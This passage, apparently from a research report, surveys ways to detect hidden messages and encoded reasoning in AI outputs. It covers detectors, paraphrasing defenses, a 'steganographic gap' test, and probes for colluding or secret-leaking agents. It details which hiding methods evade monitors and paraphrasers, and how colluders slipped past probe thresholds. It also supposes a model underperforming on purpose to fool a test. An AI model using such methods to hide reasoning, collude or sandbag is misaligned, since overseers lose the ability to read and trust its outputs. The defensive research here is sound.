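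Detectors show the same weakness with other kinds of image hiding. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) studies systems that hide one picture inside another. Leading detectors did no better than guessing when the test images differed from their training images. A new detector was right at least 76.55 percent of the time across hiding systems with different designs.

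### Detectors for text

Text detectors work similarly but measure language instead of pixels. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) took 104 ordinary replies from two small language models and made three altered versions of each. One hid data in the model's choice of tokens, another in synonyms and the third in invisible characters. Their detector mainly measured the probability that two other language models assigned to the text. They tested it on topics that were not in its training data.

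One way to score a detector is to measure how often it rates a random text with a payload as more suspicious than a random text without one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The detector scored 98.6 percent when the payload was in the choice of tokens, but only 72.5 percent when it was in the choice of synonyms. A simple scan found all the invisible characters.

The amount of hidden data may explain much of the difference. The first method hid about one bit per token, or dozens to hundreds of bits per reply, while the synonyms carried one to four bits in total. A detector trained only on synonyms still scored just 74 percent, so a lack of training on them was not the main problem.

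A developer using a detector also has to decide how suspicious a text must be to raise an alert. Dimgba and Williams chose a cautious setting meant to flag about 1 percent of clean replies. At that setting, the detector caught 51 of the 104 payloads hidden in token choices but only one of the 104 hidden in synonyms. It flagged one clean reply.

Some hiding methods defeat text detectors altogether, as expected from the proofs of undetectability. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, detectors built from the language models BERT and RoBERTa were right about half the time. Three people who read a mix of 250 texts with payloads and 250 without also struggled to tell them apart.

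Detection methods have adapted to large language models more slowly than hiding methods have. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, reviewed 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods. Most of the hiding methods that generate text can use large language models, but most of the detection methods have not yet been adapted to them. The five detectors that researchers most often use to test new hiding methods date from 2019 and 2020. When a paper reports that its hidden messages escaped detection, they may therefore have been tested only against fairly old detectors.

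A monitor can also search for messages in known patterns, which doesn't require clean examples. But it will find only the patterns it looks for, which is why the first program Tailor and colleagues wrote missed hundreds of Gemini's messages. Finding a message doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide it, since a pattern can occur by chance.

### Why AI reasoning has no clean baseline

Dimgba and Williams knew which replies were clean because they had made all the altered versions themselves. A developer who inspects a model's chain of thought has no set of examples known to be clean and, as Anwar and colleagues argue, can't assemble one without already being able to detect hidden reasoning.

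The obvious substitutes all have problems. A developer could use an older model's reasoning, but models differ in style, so a detector might only learn to tell the two models apart. Reasoning from an earlier stage of the same model's training would be a closer match. However, training can change a model's vocabulary for harmless reasons, and the earlier reasoning might already contain something hidden. The developer could also collect reasoning from easy tasks, where the model would gain little by hiding anything, but the detector might then respond to task difficulty instead of a payload.

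A change in how photographs were edited was enough to turn an excellent detector into a poor one, and image editing is much simpler than a language model's style. Abecidan and colleagues could imitate each user's editing with a small filter because the editing left traces that the payload barely disturbed. There is no reason to expect a similarly simple filter to turn one model's reasoning into another's.

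Developers also lack examples of hidden content to train a detector on. *StegGNN* (2026) reports that a leading image detector needed at least 100 pairs, each a clean image and the same image with a payload, to exceed 95 percent accuracy against the paper's hiding method. Nobody has one such pair for hidden reasoning in a commercial model. A developer could ask a model to hide something and train a detector on the results, but the model might use a different method when not asked.

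Messages between agents are even harder to check because they are full of code, file names and random-looking identifiers. These vary from task to task, and many look strange even when harmless.

### Asking another model to judge

A language model can check text for hidden content without a collection of clean examples, because it learned in training what ordinary writing looks like. Developers can use the same model to check reasoning, emails and code, and it can explain why it flagged something. But this method looks for unusual text, and text can carry hidden content without being unusual.

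In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) used GPT-3.5 to score answers from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness and penalized any answer above 0.5. This worked against the most blatant hiding methods, which filled answers with things like long, made-up acronyms. Methods that accounted for the scoring could avoid high scores, but they carried less information.

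A newer judge had the same limitation. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* used GPT-5 mini to rate how conspicuous texts were from 1 to 10, counting 3 or less as inconspicuous. In a check, the judge correctly gave high scores to conspicuous insertions. But it rated text produced by most of the paper's hiding methods as inconspicuous, just like harmless text.

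Fine-tuning language models to detect steganographic text improves detection. The fine-tuned models in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) outperformed earlier detectors and still worked on kinds of text they had not trained on. They relied on whether the text was fluent and made sense, and were most likely to miss short, fluent texts. More capable models write more fluently, so this clue may become less useful.

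Judges can also flag harmless text. Anwar and colleagues point out that strange wording can be a leftover from training, which may fully explain o3's odd use of words such as "vantage". In Emergence's simulated towns, a judge that flagged every message people couldn't follow would at first have flagged more than half of the messages from agents running on Gemini, although many of these were just shorthand.

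*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes grading reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether a person can follow it, and separately on whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer. These grades can show that a model's reasoning is becoming harder to read, but clear prose containing a hidden message could still get full marks for readability.

### Ten payloads in a million outputs

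Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when payloads are rare. Suppose a company's agents write a million outputs and 10 of them contain a payload. A detector that catches 99 percent of payloads will probably catch all 10. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,990 clean outputs, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,000 will be genuine.

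If a reviewer took five minutes to check each alert, checking them all would take more than 20 working weeks, and the reviewer still might not recognize the genuine ones. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) notes that an observer may detect steganography without being able to recover the payload. If the sender encrypted the message before hiding it, the reviewer has only a text that scored slightly higher than usual.

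Laboratory tests can obscure this problem because they contain so many payloads. In the test by Dimgba and Williams, three-quarters of the texts contained a payload, so a program that flagged everything would have been right 75 percent of the time. They warn that their test does not reflect how often payloads occur in real traffic.

For half of the alerts in the example to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean output in 100,000. To be 95 percent confident that its false alarm rate was this low, a developer would need to test it on about 300,000 clean outputs without a single false alarm. Dimgba and Williams tested 104 clean replies and got one false alarm, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.02 to 5 percent. In a million clean outputs, that could mean from a few hundred to 50,000 false alarms.

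If a second detector with the same error rates checked all 10,000 alerts, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, only about 100 false alarms would remain. But two detectors that look for unusual wording will often make the same mistakes. Combining many outputs from one agent may be more useful, since faint evidence adds up across messages. This works only if the agent keeps hiding content in a similar way and the developer knows what its normal messages look like.

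### Compressing images

A developer who can't tell which outputs have a payload can instead alter all of them. Many methods hide data in the fine detail that JPEG compression discards, so compression can destroy the payload, as it did with CycleGAN's maps.

Compression may not remove hidden content, because its effects are predictable. *Towards Imperceptible JPEG Image Hiding* (2025) describes an image-hiding network whose training included JPEG compression, which gives a system a chance to learn to withstand it. Stronger compression removes more detail, but people eventually notice the loss.

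Text has no direct equivalent. Programs that compress text normally restore every character exactly, so a message hidden in the wording survives. Yan and colleagues mention this resistance to compression as one reason for interest in hiding information in text. To disturb the hidden message, a developer has to change the words.

### Rewriting text

Roger and Greenblatt's main experiment tested paraphrasing as a defense. They wrote programs that hid random messages in answers to questions, often using GPT-4, and then had the weaker GPT-3.5 reword the answers. They chose a weaker model because a paraphraser that could read the hidden message might also preserve it. Their programs could use methods that models of the time probably could not have used alone, which made the test stricter.

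Under the best conditions, no more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text survived on average. At that rate, the 100-word instruction in the previous section would need about 270,000 words of cover text, compared with 3,600 words at one bit per token. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that this would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. But a single bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether another agent should go ahead with a plan.

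Rewording had little effect on the quality of answers to math problems, but it reduced quality by 8 percent on open-ended requests. It added about 5 percent to the cost of running GPT-4, at October 2023 prices, and would have made users wait about 50 percent longer. Roger and Greenblatt also expected problems with computer code, because a weaker model may not understand a program well enough to change it safely. The problem could grow if the best models become much more capable than the models that developers trust to rewrite their work.

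Later studies found that paraphrasing was less reliable. It did not fully stop the hidden messages in experiments by Mathew and colleagues. In 2026, Anwar and colleagues tested it on summaries of loan applications. They trained a model to hide one fact about each applicant in a summary, using one of six codes, and to use that fact when deciding whether to approve the loan. The model's decisions were always correct when it had the hidden fact, while even a good decision-maker without it could be right only about 70 percent of the time.

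They tried two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. A light rewrite completely removed only one of the six codes, and with the other five the model was still right 84 to 100 percent of the time. An aggressive rewrite weakened four codes considerably but left two almost intact. A paraphraser has to keep a text's meaning while removing anything hidden in it, and these aims can conflict.

These results are compatible with the 2023 experiment. Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing usually left fewer than two bits per answer, and each code in the loan experiment needed to carry only one. The researchers in that experiment also taught the model its codes directly, and they acknowledge that codes that arise on their own during training might be less precise and easier to disrupt.

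The aggressive rewrite also damaged useful information. A language model compared summaries before and after rewriting and rated the content worse in 16 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for the light rewrite. One rewrite mislabeled yearly expenses of $18,742 as monthly, and another changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

Such mistakes affected decisions even when a summary contained nothing hidden. A model that had never learned the codes rejected 67 percent of the applications it should have when it read the original summaries, but only 59 percent after the aggressive rewrite. The vaguer wording had removed some of the details that counted against the applicants. A company that rewrote every message between its agents could introduce similar errors throughout its work.

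Rewriting only suspicious texts would avoid much of this damage, but the defense then depends on the detector's accuracy. Dimgba and Williams measured both approaches. The table shows how many of the 104 payloads of each kind the defense destroyed, and how many of the 104 clean replies it rewrote.

| | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payloads in token choices destroyed | 104 | 104 | 51 |
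| Payloads in synonyms destroyed | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Clean replies rewritten | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriting itself worked almost perfectly on these payloads, even though a small model did it. With the cautious detector, nearly all the synonym payloads got through because it never sent them to be rewritten, so a better paraphraser would not have helped. The sensitive detector stopped most of them but also sent a third of the clean replies to be rewritten.

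Anwar and colleagues also question the use of paraphrasing to test whether a model relies on hidden reasoning. If the model doesn't perform worse after its reasoning is paraphrased, there may have been nothing hidden, or the hidden content may have survived. If it does perform worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged useful information. In Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview, paraphrasing did not make the model worse at math, but hidden content could have survived there too. The result is still some evidence against encoded reasoning, because mathematical working may leave less room for hidden content than a loan summary does.

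## Can hidden content be found through its effects or inside the model?

A warden who sees nothing wrong with the prisoners' letters may still notice that one prisoner always knows when the guards change shift. Anwar and colleagues use this idea to detect hidden content. They give the same text to the suspected model and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. A payload helps only a reader who can decode it, so if the text helps the suspected model much more, it probably contains something that the trusted model can't read.

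Unlike most statistical tests, this comparison doesn't require a collection of clean text. It could even expose perfectly secure steganography, because a text can match the reference distribution exactly and still change what its reader does.

### Usable information and the steganographic gap

An encrypted page contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can't do anything with it. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure usable information, which is how much better a particular reader does at a task with the text than without it:

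I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

Here U is the best average score the reader can achieve. The auditor, meaning whoever runs the test, chooses the task and the score, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two models' usable information:

gap = I(suspected) − I(trusted)

Dividing the gap by the suspected model's usable information gives the normalised gap:

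normalised gap = 1 − I(trusted) / I(suspected)

Suppose both models answer 40 percent of questions correctly without the text. With it, the suspected model answers 90 percent correctly and the trusted model 50 percent. The text raises the suspected model's score by 50 points and the trusted model's by 10, so the gap is 40 points. The normalised gap is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8, which means the trusted model gained four-fifths less than the suspected model. A value of 0 would mean that the text helped both models equally, and a value of 1 that it helped only the suspected model.

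All four percentages are estimates. If each came from a separate set of 100 questions, the 40-point gap would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The normalised gap is even less reliable when the text hardly helps the suspected model, because its denominator is then close to zero.

The size of the gap depends on how useful the payload is, regardless of its length. A single bit that tells a model which of two answers is correct can produce a large gap, while pages of hidden poetry would produce none. In Cachin's theory, by contrast, length matters, and a short payload is generally easier to hide than a long one.

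To test a model's chain of thought, the auditor has the model write out its reasoning, then gives that reasoning to both models and asks each to answer without reasoning further.

### Tests with planted codes

Because current models have little steganographic ability, Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted. In the simplest experiment, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on math problems, general knowledge questions and coin flips. The trusted model was the same Qwen model, but it was given a version with a varying share of the words in a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The suspected model was given the plain version, as if it had decoded the cipher perfectly. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were.

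With a weaker trusted model of only 3 billion parameters, the gap was negative when few words were in cipher. A weaker model has more room to improve when given another model's reasoning. Suppose the text raises the suspected model's score from 80 to 90 percent and the weak model's from 30 to 70 percent. The gap is then 10 − 40 = −30 points. A poor choice of trusted model can therefore conceal a payload, because the gap can be negative even if the text contains a code that only the suspected model can read.

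The researchers also used reinforcement learning to teach models code words for the coin task. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another had two words for each side and could also write "East" or "West". A third learned no code. The table shows the normalised gap for three pairings.

| Suspected model | Trusted model | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 0.92 |
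| Two code words | No code words | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |

The gap was close to zero when the same model played both parts. In each of the last two rows, the trusted model didn't know two of the code words, yet the gaps were very different. The number of words a model doesn't know is therefore a poor guide to how much it can understand.

In a harder test, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote a program with a backdoor. The auditing task was to recover the secret input that opened the backdoor. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller when the trusted model was based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on GPT-5, the generally more capable model. They suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them read the cipher, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards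 interfered.

### Codes that anyone can read

A model can also pass on information indirectly but not secretly. In one experiment with loan applications, the correct decision was to reject every English applicant and accept every Welsh one. The model had to summarize each application and then decide from the summary. The researchers trained it to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and penalized it for mentioning nationality.

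The trained model made the right decision about 90 percent of the time, while the rule it was supposed to follow, that income should exceed expenses, would have been right only 70 percent of the time. But the untrained version did just as well when it read the same summaries, and it benefited more from them than the trained model did, so the normalised gap was −1. Any competent reader could tell the decision from the tone of the summaries, so by this measure the summaries were not steganographic.

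The result also shows that the gap doesn't measure bias. The summaries carried the effects of discrimination by nationality, but a person who looked only for hidden codes would have approved them. Anwar and colleagues report that the task's designers, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, had trained a model on it for much longer. That model also began with tone that anyone could interpret, but it later switched to a private code that did produce a positive gap.

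If the code is simple enough, a trusted model can learn to read it. When the trusted model thought for longer about the coin task, it worked out more often that "Sun" meant heads, and the gap shrank. The researchers also trained a small model to paraphrase the reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalizing it when the suspected model's answer changed. This nearly eliminated the gap, because the trusted model could now use the information too. The paraphraser makes the hidden information readable so that a monitor can judge it, whereas other paraphrasing defenses try to destroy it.

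### What the comparison can miss

The auditor has to choose a task that the hidden content helps with. In another test with the letter cipher, the researchers left numbers unchanged and added remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" to some of the reasoning. When the task was to answer the original math questions, the gap stayed near zero, because the numbers were enough. When the task was to tell whether the reasoning contained such a remark, the gap rose sharply. Math problems would also miss hidden instructions to another agent about where to leave a file, because the instructions wouldn't help either model solve them. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tasks based on specific threats, but this can't cover a threat that nobody has thought of.

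The auditor must also be able to save the text, show it to both models and observe their responses without real-world consequences. This is fairly easy with a chain of thought, but much harder with a message whose meaning depends on the state of a website at a particular moment. The payload must affect the response during the test. If it told a model to do something next month, the test would find no gap.

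Even a positive gap can appear without hidden encoding, because the trusted model may lack some skill or the auditor may have given it poor instructions. If the gap persists with several capable trusted models, hidden encoding becomes more likely. But the gap doesn't show whether any encoding was accidental, incidental or deliberate.

A model that recognized the test could also do badly on purpose, so that the text seemed less useful to it than it was. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because a model that completely ignored its own reasoning would look suspicious. It would have to match the trusted model's performance without knowing which model that was. They have not tested whether a model could do this. Their experiments show that the measure responds to codes that researchers planted, but they have not yet shown that it can find a code that arose on its own.

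### Testing for the ability through training

In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 4, 2026), Shiromani and colleagues argue that knowing whether a model can reason steganographically, even before it has been caught doing so, would help developers judge its safety. They look for this ability through transfer learning, in which what a model has learned from one task affects how it learns another.

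How quickly a model learns a related task could reveal a skill that is hard to observe directly. A violinist usually learns the viola faster than a beginner does, so an unusually fast learner may have played something similar before. Similarly, a model that could already reason in one private code might need less training to reason in a new one. A developer who noticed this fast learning could suspect the ability without finding the original code.

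Speed of learning is hard to interpret without a good comparison. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, one model learned a hidden task more than three times as fast as another, though there was no reason to think the faster model had practiced. An earlier version of the same model would be a better comparison than a different model, although later training may also make the model learn faster in general. The choice of task also matters. Models that learned steganographic messaging often failed to learn steganographic reasoning, so quick progress at messaging would be little evidence of hidden reasoning.

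According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic collected reasoning from a model after reinforcement learning and had another model paraphrase it. The company then fine-tuned the original base model on each version and compared the results. If the base model learned more from the exact wording than from the paraphrase, the wording might contain a code. This test has the same weaknesses as paraphrasing, and it could also miss a real code if the base model fails to learn it from the examples.

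### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in these numbers. A typical probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alert if the total is high enough. To choose the weights, researchers record activations from labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and find the weights that best separate the two groups.

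Such probes can detect a model lying even when its words look honest, but they sometimes also flag honest text about deception. A probe responds to whatever differs between its training examples, which may not be what the researchers intended it to detect.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for groups of agents secretly working together. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts. In the first, committees of agents discuss 50 different cases, and in some runs a few agents have secret instructions to steer the decision. The second part contains other kinds of sabotage, such as getting bad code through a review. In the third, agents play blackjack and use steganography to share information about the cards, hiding signals in their public messages.

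A probe gives each agent a score, and the researchers need to combine the scores without knowing which agents are colluding. Among four agents there are 11 possible groups of two or more, and among 20 agents there are more than a million. One approach compares how likely the scores would be if each possible group were colluding, while simpler ones use only the highest score or the difference between the scores of the most suspicious agents and the rest.

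The researchers trained the probes only on the committees and applied them to blackjack. For each of the four models tested, the best method ranked a random colluding game above a random honest one 99 to 100 percent of the time. Language models that read the messages could not tell the games apart unless they had seen examples of that kind of signaling. Given examples from the committees instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

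This is the strongest evidence so far that probes can find collusion that readers miss. But no one way of combining the scores was best on every task, so a developer monitoring a new system wouldn't know in advance which to use. The colluding agents were also following instructions to collude. The probes transferred only partly when Rose and colleagues applied them to other researchers' simulations, in which collusion had developed without instructions. Text monitors would have struggled there too, since in one of these simulations the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 cases.

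### The instruction or the decision?

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) identified a likely reason for the near-perfect scores. In the earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, even if it could not detect what the agent had decided to do.

The researchers ran 2,500 committee discussions with Qwen3-14B and added agents that received the same secret instruction but refused to follow it. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method ranked colluders above refusers only 46 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A new probe, also trained on examples of refusers, did so almost 100 percent of the time. But the refusers' prompts also contained a sentence saying they had decided not to take part. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages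 and rescored the same public messages, the new probe's accuracy fell to 61 percent. It fell to between 75 and 80 percent in a code review task and with two other models.

The timing of the test can also inflate the results. If researchers score a discussion after the committee has voted, a detector can identify collusion from the votes alone. A rule that only checked for a vote in favor of the colluders' option ranked discussions correctly 99 percent of the time without access to the model, but it found nothing when applied before the vote. The table shows how many collusion attempts different detectors caught before the vote, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent discussions.

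| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on colluders and honest agents | 6% |
| Best language model reading the public messages | 25% |
| Probe that also learned from refusers | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |

For the last probe, the researchers gave every agent the same instruction and let each one choose whether to collude, so the probe couldn't use the instruction to tell colluders from refusers. It still ranked colluders above refusers 73 percent of the time after the researchers removed the instruction from the text. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision, but much less than the first results suggested. As a monitor, the probe would miss more than half of the attempts. If one discussion in 1,000 involved collusion, about 22 of every 23 alerts would be false.

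A probe that detects an instruction can still be useful to someone who can see an agent's activations and public messages but not its prompt. Reading the public messages more carefully would not make up for the missing prompt, because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the group's preferred option before the vote.

Mohsin and Rahman also fine-tuned the goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned collusion. Probes trained only on agents instructed to collude ranked these agents above honest ones 99.5 percent of the time, even in messages written before any colluder had openly argued for the group's preferred option. This is encouraging because a developer is more likely to miss a goal in the weights than one in a prompt. But the researchers created the goal by training on colluders' replies, and they acknowledge that the probes may have picked up some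 other trace of that training.

A probe can rank agents well in a new setting and still be hard to use there, because the developer has to choose the score at which to raise an alert. When Mohsin and Rahman changed the wording of the prompts, their alert level no longer kept false alarms to the intended rate. They also cite an experiment by Das and colleagues in which colluders learned that a probe was monitoring them. The probe still ranked agents almost as well, but it caught fewer colluders at a fixed alert level.

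### Models trained to leak secrets

Probes can also help find a model that someone has altered to leak information from its prompts through ordinary-looking text. Comparing the altered model's output with the original model's is not enough, because any fine-tuning changes word choice. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* proves that such a model can hide a large amount of data while standard measures of change stay within the normal range for fine-tuning.

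Ordinary performance tests may not help either. The altered models in *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) scored on average between 0.8 and 6.4 percent lower on standard benchmarks, and most individual results stayed within 2 percent of the original model's. A company that checked only how well a downloaded model performed would probably accept an altered one.

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* instead put known secrets in the prompts and trained probes to read them from the later layers of the network, closer to where the model chooses its next word. The probes read the secrets up to 33 percent more accurately in altered models than in the originals, probably because an altered model has to keep the secret available while it chooses its words, whereas an ordinary model can ignore it. The difference remained even when nobody could have recovered the secret from the text.

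A probe that can read the secret doesn't prove that the model is leaking it. The original model also has the secret in its prompt, and a model that isn't leaking the secret might still need it for a legitimate task. The evidence is the difference between the two versions, so the developer needs an untampered copy of the original. The developer also has to guess what kind of secret the model might leak, since a probe trained on four-letter codes may not recognize a customer's address.

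*Now You (Still) See Me* turned this kind of comparison into a rule. The researchers measured how much a probe result normally varies in the original model and flagged a suspect model only if its result fell outside the middle 95 percent of that range in every layer they tracked. This guards against false alarms from a chance difference in one layer, but a suspect model passes if its result looks normal in even one tracked layer.

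### Who could run these tests

Unlike statistical tests and model judges, the methods in this section need more than the text. What an outsider can do with them depends mostly on whether the company has published the model's weights.

| Method | What it needs | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Steganographic gap | The full text, a way to give it back to the suspected model, a comparable trusted model and a task with known answers | The developer, and an outsider who can see the text and query the model |
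| Transfer-learning test | Permission to train the model, and a comparison for its learning speed | The developer, and an outsider if the weights are public or the company sells fine-tuning |
| Probes | The model's activations and labeled examples | The developer, and an outsider if the weights are public or the company grants special access |

A customer who builds agents on another company's model counts as an outsider here. The customer could measure the gap for messages between agents, because those messages pass through the customer's software. But the customer usually sees only a summary of the model's chain of thought, and that summary might leave out the payload.

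Fine-tuning services give outsiders some access to commercial models. Anwar and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4.1. These services don't normally reveal activations, so outsiders could use them to run a transfer-learning test but not a probe. An outsider with enough computing power could run all three tests on a publicly available model, though probing a fine-tuned model would also require the version from before the fine-tuning.

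Developers have the access needed to use both probes and transfer-learning tests. A trained probe adds little computation, so a developer could run it on every message and send the most suspicious ones for a slower comparison with a trusted model. A transfer-learning test requires a new training run, so it is better suited to checking a model before release than to monitoring it in use.

Even official investigators can lack access to the model they are studying. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not question the main model, so they could not test whether it understood something in the agents' messages that other models did not.
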